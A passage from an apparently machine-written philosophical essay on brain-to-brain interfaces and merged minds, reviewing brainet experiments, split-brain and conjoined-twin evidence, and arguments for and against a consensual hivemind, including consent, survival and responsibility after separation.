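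*Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* (Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues, 2015) describes how the group later connected four rat brains into an "organic computer". One task was to forecast the weather from an airport's data. The rats knew nothing about weather. The researchers converted the data into stimulation and read the rats' brain activity as the forecast, so the signals' meaning came entirely from the researchers' code.

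In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015), three monkeys moved a virtual arm together. Each monkey controlled two of the three dimensions, so none could make the full movement alone. With long training, the monkeys coordinated better and their brain activity became more correlated. But the system only recorded this activity and sent no signals back into their brains. Doing the same task and seeing its results could explain the correlation without any sharing of experience.

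### A signal and a thought

The human experiments transferred less of the sender's mind than the word "communication" suggests. In BrainNet, EEG detected which light a sender was looking at. A sender who looked at the "yes" light without thinking about the block would have sent the same signal as one who had worked out that the block should turn. The receiver saw a flash that looked nothing like a block, and it meant "yes" only because the researchers had told everyone it did.

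Rao's experiment transferred a movement but not the intention behind it. The sender imagined a hand movement and the receiver's hand moved, but Stocco and colleagues point out that the receiver felt no desire to move.

Even an emotional message can work this way. Zohny and Savulescu imagine Sarah, whose headband recognises the brain pattern for "I love you" and plays the words in her partner's ear in a copy of her voice. When her partner pictures holding her hand, an implant warms her palm. Zohny and Savulescu think a hobbyist could in principle build this with existing technology, and they consider the couple hardly more merged than any other. Sarah learns what her partner feels, but she does not feel it herself. For her to share his experience, the device would have to produce in her something like what is happening in him.

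### Joining two brains like two hemispheres

Danaher and Petersen describe two proposals for a much closer connection. In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola suggest an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that would fit smoothly into two or more brains and let them work as a single whole. If Ana and Ben stored a memory in a shared exocortex, for instance, neither would have to describe it to the other.

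The philosopher Paul Churchland compares linked brains to the two halves of one brain, which communicate through a bundle of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum. He treats the halves as two systems that had to learn to understand each other. He imagines an implant that nerve cells would grow into and that would exchange signals by microwave with an implant in someone else's head. People linked this way would know each other "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally", meaning without needing to put their thoughts into sentences.

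Both ideas are attractive because the brains would learn to use the connection themselves, so engineers would not have to work out what each signal means. But unlike the two halves of one brain, which grow up together, Ana's and Ben's brains have developed separately for decades. Existing links already need adjusting to each person. Stocco's team had to find the best spot on each receiver's head and the pulse strength that produced a flash. An exocortex would have to match far more than one spot, and nobody knows whether adult brains could learn to do the rest.

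### Split brains and joined twins

Experiments on patients whose corpus callosum has been surgically cut show how much the two halves of the brain depend on it to share information. If researchers show a word only to the right half, the patient usually says he saw nothing, because the left half controls speech. But his left hand, which the right half controls, can pick out the object the word names. If asked why he chose it, he may invent a reason. When researchers questioned the two halves of one boy's brain separately about his future, the right half chose racing driver and the left chose draftsman.

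These cases suggest that cutting a connection can leave two partly separate systems in one head, and some philosophers think there are then two streams of consciousness. The cases do not show that adding a connection would join two people. People born without a corpus callosum have relatively few problems, because their brains adapt by using other pathways. This is encouraging evidence that brains are flexible, but it comes from brains that developed without the connection from the start.

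The best evidence for a connection between two people's brains comes from Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins joined at the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from the senses. Zohny and Savulescu describe reports that each twin can tell what the other sees, feel touches on the other's body and move some of the other's limbs. Both react when one is hurt. The twins also say they can talk to each other silently, though Zohny and Savulescu know of no test of this.

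The twins' case makes it more plausible that one person could access another's sensations. It also suggests that people can share sensations without sharing preferences, because Krista reacts with dislike when Tatiana eats certain foods. But the twins have been connected since before birth, and no experiment can settle whether they share one experience or have two very similar ones.

### Four kinds of collective mind

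Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Minds*, classify the technologies on two scales. Directness is how far a device acts on the brain itself and not through speech, writing or other ordinary channels. Directionality is how far everyone both sends and receives. Combining the two gives four types:

| Type | Acts directly on the brain? | Flow of information | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
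| DigiMind | Hardly | Limited | A group chat |
| UniMind | Yes | From a few senders to a few receivers | BrainNet |
| NetMind | Hardly | Among many people | Software that combines thousands of people's judgements |
| MacroMind | Yes | Among many people in all directions | None yet |

UniMinds and MacroMinds can be weak, meaning that separate people work together, or strong, meaning that a new joint entity is created. Lyreskog and colleagues classify nearly all current brain-to-brain interfaces as UniMinds. If these interfaces count as collective minds at all, they are surely weak ones.

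The classification describes equipment, so it does not measure either kind of unity. A MacroMind could send huge amounts of data between brains without any shared experience, and a close couple with no equipment could agree on almost everything. The classification is more useful for deciding who is responsible. On a common philosophical account, people act together only if each of them intends to act together and they all know this. The three monkeys did not know the others existed, yet Lyreskog and colleagues think they solved the task as a collective. That is a reasonable description of the result, but a computer combined the monkeys' signals, and the case gives little reason to think that an agent beyond the three monkeys was moving the arm.

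People in such a network may know as little as the monkeys did. Lyreskog's blog post *How Brain-to-Brain Interfaces Will Make Things Difficult for Us* notes that they need not share goals or even know whether they are working with a person or a computer. In a large NetMind, perhaps nobody would feel that they made the decision.

### A desire from nowhere

Lyreskog and colleagues also worry that future interfaces could create new desires or intentions in a person, and that their origin might be unclear. Suppose Ana and Ben get a better device, and Ben wakes up wanting the drug he has always refused. The desire could be his own reaction to a bad night, Ana's desire copied into him by the device, or a product of software meant only to clean up the signal. Ben may be unable to tell which it is from how the desire feels.

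No experiment has produced a desire like this, and people already pick up wishes from friends and advertisements without noticing. But someone who suspects an advertisement can look at it again and consider whether it persuaded him, while a signal that bypasses the senses may leave him nothing to examine. The worry is more serious because Ben might explain his new desire as confidently as the split-brain patients, who sincerely gave reasons for choices that the speaking half of the brain had not made.

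A log of everything the device delivered would help trace the desire only if it arrived as a recognisable signal. If Ana's pain, Ben's memories and the software's corrections combined to produce the desire, it might have no single source. This matters because a doctor would normally treat Ben's request for the drug as his consent.

### What engineering could and could not settle

BrainNet achieved a small degree of rational unity, since three people pursued one goal and combined their judgements during a game. They could have done the same by telephone, and the unity came more from the rules of the game than from the link. No device has yet been shown to produce phenomenological unity between people. The Hogan twins may have some, but it is an extrapolation to conclude from their case that a device could produce it between two adults, and a much larger one to conclude that a society of minds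 could be linked this way.

Some obstacles are technical. Magnetic pulses are slow and imprecise and reach only areas near the skull, while implants require surgery. Rao and colleagues expected links in the near future to carry only sights, sounds and movements, because scientists understand much less about how the brain represents abstract ideas. Better implants and more knowledge of the brain could reduce these problems.

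Other obstacles would remain even with perfect equipment. Zohny and Savulescu point out that two merged people with bodies in different places might be unable to find their way around, and that their experience is hard to imagine. With more bandwidth, we still would not know whether Ana and Ben had one pain or two matching ones, or which of them should decide about the drug.

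## Whether merging minds would be good for those who merge

Even if engineers could merge Ana and Ben completely, the two would still have to decide whether they wanted it. Danaher and Petersen imagine a gentler version of the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb whole civilisations into one mind by force. This gentler collective visits Earth and lets each person choose whether to join. They tentatively argue that joining could be good, even if the members dissolve into the whole. In his blog post *In Defence of the Hivemind Society (New Paper)* (2020), Danaher invited other philosophers to criticise or even ridicule the argument.

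### Openness to other values

The opening argument is a warm-up, meant only to make the idea worth considering:

1. If moral norms change dramatically over time and between cultures, we should accept that ours may be wrong and be willing to consider or experiment with others.
2. Moral norms do change in this way.
3. Individualism, which treats the individual as the main object of moral concern, is one such set of norms.
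4. So we should be open to alternatives to individualism, including a hivemind society.

Danaher and Petersen support the second premise by pointing out that a white European man in the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery and denied women the legal rights that men had. They support the third by citing early Greek societies that put the family and the state before the individual, and Buddhist traditions that deny there is a self in the usual Western sense.

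The conclusion is modest and hard to reject. But it supports openness to any unfamiliar value, so we still need standards for deciding which ones to try. Danaher and Petersen accept this and take their standards from long-established values such as intimacy and impartiality. Their historical example is also a better argument for openness than for hiveminds. Abolishing slavery and giving women legal rights protected individuals whom others had used for their own ends, but a hivemind would give the individual less protection.

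### A morality that is hard to imagine

The philosopher Tim Christie doubts that we can judge such a society. In *Natural Separateness* (2009), he describes a Borg-like people who share much of their experience, and asks which of our moral norms would have to change. He concludes that the differences would be "so substantial that it is hard to imagine" them. Christie accepts Parfit's view that the boundary between people is not a deep metaphysical fact, but he thinks the boundary still matters because human morality suits creatures who are naturally separate. Privacy, for example, makes little sense among people who feel everything their neighbours feel.

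Danaher and Petersen reply that the change could be gradual. People already share photos and thoughts online. A button on the skull might let a woman at a party silently tell her husband that she wants to leave. Later, a grandmother might watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes, and eventually people might share emotions. People could justify each step by the values they held at the time, even if the final result was very different from where they began.

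This makes each step easier to imagine, but not the final state. Each step may also change the values that people use to judge the next one. Ana and Ben could approve every step and still end up in a state that both would have refused at the start, and by then nobody would be left who objected to it. Merging gradually is much safer if they can go back.

*Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2021) raises the possibility that merging is a "transformative experience", the philosopher L. A. Paul's term for an experience that we cannot rationally evaluate until we have had it. That would count against confidently accepting or confidently rejecting a merger. Christie's conclusion is similarly limited, because a morality that we can't imagine need not be worse than ours.

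### Four reasons to merge

Danaher and Petersen then argue that a hivemind could be desirable. It only has to provide some important goods and make up for significant losses, not preserve everything we value, since every way of life involves trade-offs.

One of these goods is intimacy. Friends and lovers try to get past each other's exteriors but never feel what the other feels, and shared experience would remove that barrier. Danaher and Petersen consider the objection that intimacy needs two people. They reply that members of a hivemind might keep some individuality, and that nothing in the idea of intimacy requires us to stop short of merging. The first reply is good, but it defends only a partial merger. The second is less convincing. Ana values Ben's affection partly because it comes from someone else who could have withheld it, and a merged mind's affection for itself would not be like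 that.

Hiveminds might also solve problems better. Modern science depends on large teams, and some papers are so complex that no one person understands everything in them. Danaher and Petersen expect further progress to require people to think together even more closely. To the objection that achievements matter only when individuals achieve them, they reply that finding a cure for cancer matters far more than who finds it. That is true, but patients can benefit from the cure without merging with anyone. Danaher and Petersen also argue that good experiences and achievements have value whoever has them. This may show that a thriving merged mind would be good for the world, but it would not be good for Ana if she no longer exists.

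The argument from impartiality for merging minds is that individualism encourages people to favour themselves. Parfit wrote that when he stopped believing in a deep fact about his own identity, "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared". Some Buddhists trace greed, pride and jealousy to attachment to the self. Danaher and Petersen think that seeing everyone as part of one mind would be a perfected form of altruism, but they grant that individualism also supports virtues such as care, courage and charity.

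Lyreskog and colleagues note that a collective mind could be partial too. Ana and Ben would stop favouring themselves over each other, but they might still favour their joint interests over Carla's. Only a merger of all humanity would rule out favouritism among people. Even then, the merged mind's concern for its members would be closer to prudence than to altruism, because it would be looking after itself.

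Finally, a merged life could be meaningful. The main secular theories hold that meaning comes from satisfying experiences, from bringing about valuable things, or from both. None requires a separate individual to do this, so a collective could qualify. Following Nozick, Danaher and Petersen add that people may find meaning by going beyond their own limits and becoming part of something larger. A hivemind might also offer a longer life, since companies often outlive their founders. But a company's survival does not extend its founder's life, and Ana would enjoy the hivemind's long life only if she survived joining it.

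### Nature, history and consent

Danaher and Petersen answer three objections. One is that people cannot simply give up individualism. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that each of us has one body, so our conflicting motives have to settle on one plan of action. Christie adds that humans are separate organisms, unlike the bees in a hive. Danaher and Petersen have four replies:

- Human culture already resembles a hive, because no individual has a good picture of what the whole is producing.
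- Some people do not feel like lasting individuals. The philosopher Galen Strawson describes himself as a series of short-lived selves.
- Korsgaard and Christie both accept that new technology could remove the constraints they describe.
- An individual might be larger than one human body, so a hivemind could itself be an individual and keep many of the values we attach to individuality.

The reply about technology refutes the claim that individualism is inescapable, but the other replies are weaker. A team that no member fully understands still consists of separate people, and Strawson, however he experiences his life, still acts with one body and feels only his own pain. A larger individual would preserve individuality in general, but Ana is asking what would happen to her own.

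The historical objection to merging minds is that regimes which put the collective first, including communist ones, caused misery and sacrificed millions of people. Danaher and Petersen reply that communists wanted equality and freedom, not a single group mind, and that the sacrifices often came from a belief that utopia justified them. They also suggest that past attempts at collective unity may have failed because people could not stop being separate, and that technology might change this.

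They are right about the regimes' aims. But the regimes were also dangerous because their leaders claimed to speak for everyone and silenced those who disagreed, and whoever controlled the technology of a hivemind could do the same. Using technology as suggested would increase this danger, because people could resist those regimes only as long as they had minds of their own.

The last objection is that consent may make no sense in a hivemind, or that nobody may be able to validly consent to join one, just as nobody can validly consent to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen answer that most of us still live in an individualist world, so we should follow its rules at least until people have largely merged. Slaves keep their sense of themselves but lose their freedom, whereas members of a partial hivemind could remain free to leave. Complete merger is more like voluntary euthanasia, so anyone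 who thinks people can rationally choose to die should accept that they can choose to merge. Danaher and Petersen also advise people to try moderate forms of merging before doing anything irreversible.

This is a good defence of the claim that consent is possible, but the comparison with euthanasia also shows how much Ana would be giving up. People usually defend euthanasia as a way to end suffering that nothing else can relieve, but Ana is healthy.

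### One member's loss and another's gain

The separateness of persons is an objection to making Ben worse off so that Ana can be better off, because nobody gets both the loss and the gain. If Ana and Ben shared a single stream of experience, somebody would get both. So if the objection depends on people having separate experiences, linking their minds in this way weakens it.

A partial link between minds makes it harder to add up harms. Suppose Ana and Ben both feel the pain of Ben's broken wrist, which has a badness of 6 for anyone who feels it. A drug would stop the pain but cloud Ben's thinking, which has a badness of 8 and affects only him. If we count the pain once for each person who feels it, its total badness is 12, so Ben should take the drug. But if Ana and Ben share a single pain and we count it only once, the total is 6, so he should not.

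Counting the shared pain once seems unfair to Ana, who suffers as much as she would from a pain of her own. A reasonable answer is that pain is bad largely because of its effects on the rest of a person's life. Ben worries that his wrist will not heal, and Ana cannot concentrate at work. These effects are separate even if the sensation is not, so we should count the pain twice as long as Ana and Ben share little else. The reason for counting it twice weakens as they share more of their lives.

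Zohny and Savulescu ask whether a merged couple could justifiably sacrifice one of their bodies and leave it unused. While the merger lasts, the healthy body may make up for the loss. But if they later separate and Ben wakes up in the neglected body, Ana's good health doesn't help him. The objection to trading his loss against her gain therefore still mostly applies as long as they might separate.

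Parfit gave the objection less weight even for people whose minds are not linked, and concluded that we should judge outcomes impersonally. Steuwer (2020) argues in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that this last step is a mistake. That seems right for linked minds too, since a boundary between minds can be a matter of degree and still matter morally.

### When two people count as one

Zohny and Savulescu call a fully merged couple a "singular duo" and contrast it with two looser kinds of couple. A singular duo's memories, preferences and ways of thinking come from both people but form one new psychology.

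| | Connected companions | Harmonized pair | Singular duo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they share | Calls and messages | Some thoughts and emotions, through a brain link | A whole psychology |
| Each person's control over sharing | Full | Partial | Probably little or none |
| Number of patients for a doctor | Two | Two | One |

Zohny and Savulescu list eight factors that indicate how far two people have merged. These include how much each relies on the other's brain to think or remember, how long the link lasts, and whether the two see themselves as one. They set no thresholds, so the list can show that one pair has merged further than another, but it can't show when two people have become one.

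Zohny and Savulescu propose a simpler test for doctors. If the merged mind expresses coherent desires and beliefs, it is one patient and can consent like any other. If two people still have separate interests, the doctor has two patients and must weigh their claims. They conclude that ordinary medical ethics can handle nearly all such cases, even odd ones. In one example, a singular duo wants an antidepressant, but for a few hours a week it becomes two people again, and one or both of them refuse the drug. The doctor then has to consider the autonomy of the duo and of each of the two people.

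The test has a serious weakness, because domination can also produce coherent speech. Zohny and Savulescu themselves worry that one mind could be "locked out" of a merger while the other decides everything. Such a couple would speak with one voice, just as a singular duo does. Zohny and Savulescu imagine that Sarah, the woman with the headband, has a partner who secretly stimulates her brain whenever she begins to doubt the relationship, and that she takes the renewed attachment for a natural change in her feelings.

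A doctor would therefore need to check whether the merged mind's decisions reflect both people's earlier values. Zohny and Savulescu suggest the law could require the software to show users how the link is being used and warn them about unauthorised use. This would help Sarah, but not someone who can no longer act on a warning.

### Ana and Ben part after a year

Suppose Ana and Ben merge gradually, live as a singular duo for a year, and then want to separate. Before merging, each signed an advance directive, a document stating what should happen if they later cannot decide for themselves. Both directives require the link to end after a year.

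If Ana and Ben had remained a harmonized pair, either could have left without the other's consent. Zohny and Savulescu see no reason to force anyone to share experiences, though they would still consider the interests of the partner who wants to stay. Ben could reasonably ask Ana for notice, but he could not veto her departure.

In a singular duo, only the merged mind can speak. If it wants to part, it is consenting to its own end, so the comparison with euthanasia applies to leaving as well as joining. If it changes its mind and wants to stay, its wishes conflict with the directives. Zohny and Savulescu describe a similar conflict in a patient with Parkinson's disease, whose directive requires any treatment to preserve her personality. Brain stimulation changes her personality, but she likes her new self and refuses an adjustment that might reverse the change. They conclude that directives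 are not well suited to such cases.

Following the directives would end a mind that wants to continue, but ignoring them would let a merger abolish the right to leave by changing what people want. The couple could avoid this dilemma by switching off the link every month for long enough to decide separately, and resuming only if both agreed. This works only if each can still think and decide alone, which is a good reason not to merge so fully that they lose that ability.

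Ana and Ben may each now have three groups of memories: Ana's from before the merger, Ben's from before it, and those of the shared year. Zohny and Savulescu compare a dispute over a shared memory to one between friends who took a trip together, where one friend's privacy has to be balanced against the other's freedom to speak. That comparison is sensible for the shared year. But Ana was never part of Ben's childhood, even if she now remembers it from his point of view, so she should need his permission to tell others about it.

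Erasing Ben's childhood from her memory would protect his privacy better, but it might also remove her reasons for some of what she now believes. Other memories may be impossible to divide. If the two needed both brains to recall something, separating would destroy that memory.

Questions of responsibility also remain after the merger ends. Suppose the merged mind drove too fast in June and injured Carla. Lyreskog and colleagues ask whether we should hold people whose minds are linked responsible as distinct individuals, as parts of one larger individual, or as a genuine collective, and they think existing theories do not settle this. After Ana and Ben separate, the larger individual no longer exists, so it cannot compensate Carla. The couple could agree before merging that both would be liable for damages, as business partners often are. It is harder to say who deserves blame, because perhaps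 neither Ana nor Ben decided to speed.

### Whether Ana and Ben survived

Parfit thinks that what matters in survival is Relation R, which Steuwer describes as psychological connectedness and continuity with any cause. Suppose the woman who leaves in Ana's body has 80% of Ana's earlier memories, aims and character traits and 30% of Ben's, while the man has 30% of Ana's and 80% of Ben's. What matters in Ana's survival then continues mostly in the woman and to a smaller degree in the man. On this view, we know everything important once we know these degrees.

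Parfit (1987) discusses a man who will have half, three-quarters or nine-tenths of his cells replaced with exact duplicates. On Parfit's view, whether the resulting person would be him is "an empty question". In another case, a man on Earth has only a few days to live when a machine creates a replica of him on Mars. Parfit denies that the man's prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death, although the replica is someone else. By the same reasoning, the merger need not be like death for Ana if enough of her psychology continues.

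Zohny and Savulescu think a rapid merger could break many of the direct links between Ana and her later self, and so be a kind of death. A gradual merger might preserve those links.

Other views require more than psychological links. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* describes what Parfit called the standard view, that a person is a physical object that follows a single path through space and time. On this view, if Ana's and Ben's bodies and brains kept working all year, they both survived, no matter how much their minds changed.

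On a stricter view, Ana survives only if the same subject of experience continues, meaning the particular someone who felt her pains before the merger. Whether she survived then has a definite answer, though perhaps nobody can find it. Ana's subject, Ben's, both or neither might have continued. If Ana's ended, the woman who leaves the merger is a new person who has Ana's memories and sincerely believes she is Ana. Ana would say the same things if she had survived, so the woman's testimony would not settle the matter.

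Starting with a moderate merger, as Danaher and Petersen advise, would therefore let Ana learn whether she enjoys it and can stop, but not whether she would survive a complete one. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the stricter view is right and that her subject would end, she should treat complete merger as carrying a 10% risk of death. A partial link might give her much of the same intimacy with far less risk.

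### Losing difference and losing separateness

The Borg tell their victims, "We will add your biological and technological distinctiveness to our own." They would keep what makes people different but end their existence as separate people. Difference and separateness can exist without each other, since two friends with the same opinions and tastes are separate people who aren't very different, and someone torn between two careers is one person with different aims.

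A merged mind has good reasons to keep its members' differences. If three people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, like the members of the ethics panel, their majority is right about 78% of the time. A merged mind that reasons in only one way would stay at 70%, so it would do better to keep several ways and check them against one another. It could also keep both Ana's love of music and Ben's love of mathematics, and so have a richer life than either had alone.

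But although variety within a merged mind can preserve much of what Ben contributes to others, it does not protect Ben. As a separate person, he can refuse a plan or leave, and if Ana silences him, she wrongs him. If a fully merged mind stops using his cautious way of thinking because it finds it tiresome, it has only changed its habits, because Ben is no longer a separate person who can be harmed or object. The case for links that leave both people able to refuse is therefore much stronger than the case for complete merger.

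The distinction may not be completely sharp. Sebo (2014) argues in *The Just Soul* that even one continuous person can contain more than one unit of moral concern. His example is a day self and a night self who share a body, a psychology and a life story. They can still be in what philosophers call the circumstances of justice, roughly a situation where parties with conflicting aims need fair terms for living together.

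If Sebo is right, a merged mind could owe something to its own parts. Suppose the aims that came from Ben favoured a quiet life, and the merged mind overruled them every time. Overruling them once, about where to live, would hardly matter, but a conflict that lasted for years might give those aims a claim to fair treatment. The merged mind would then need a fair way to settle a version of the problem that Ana and Ben had when they were two people.
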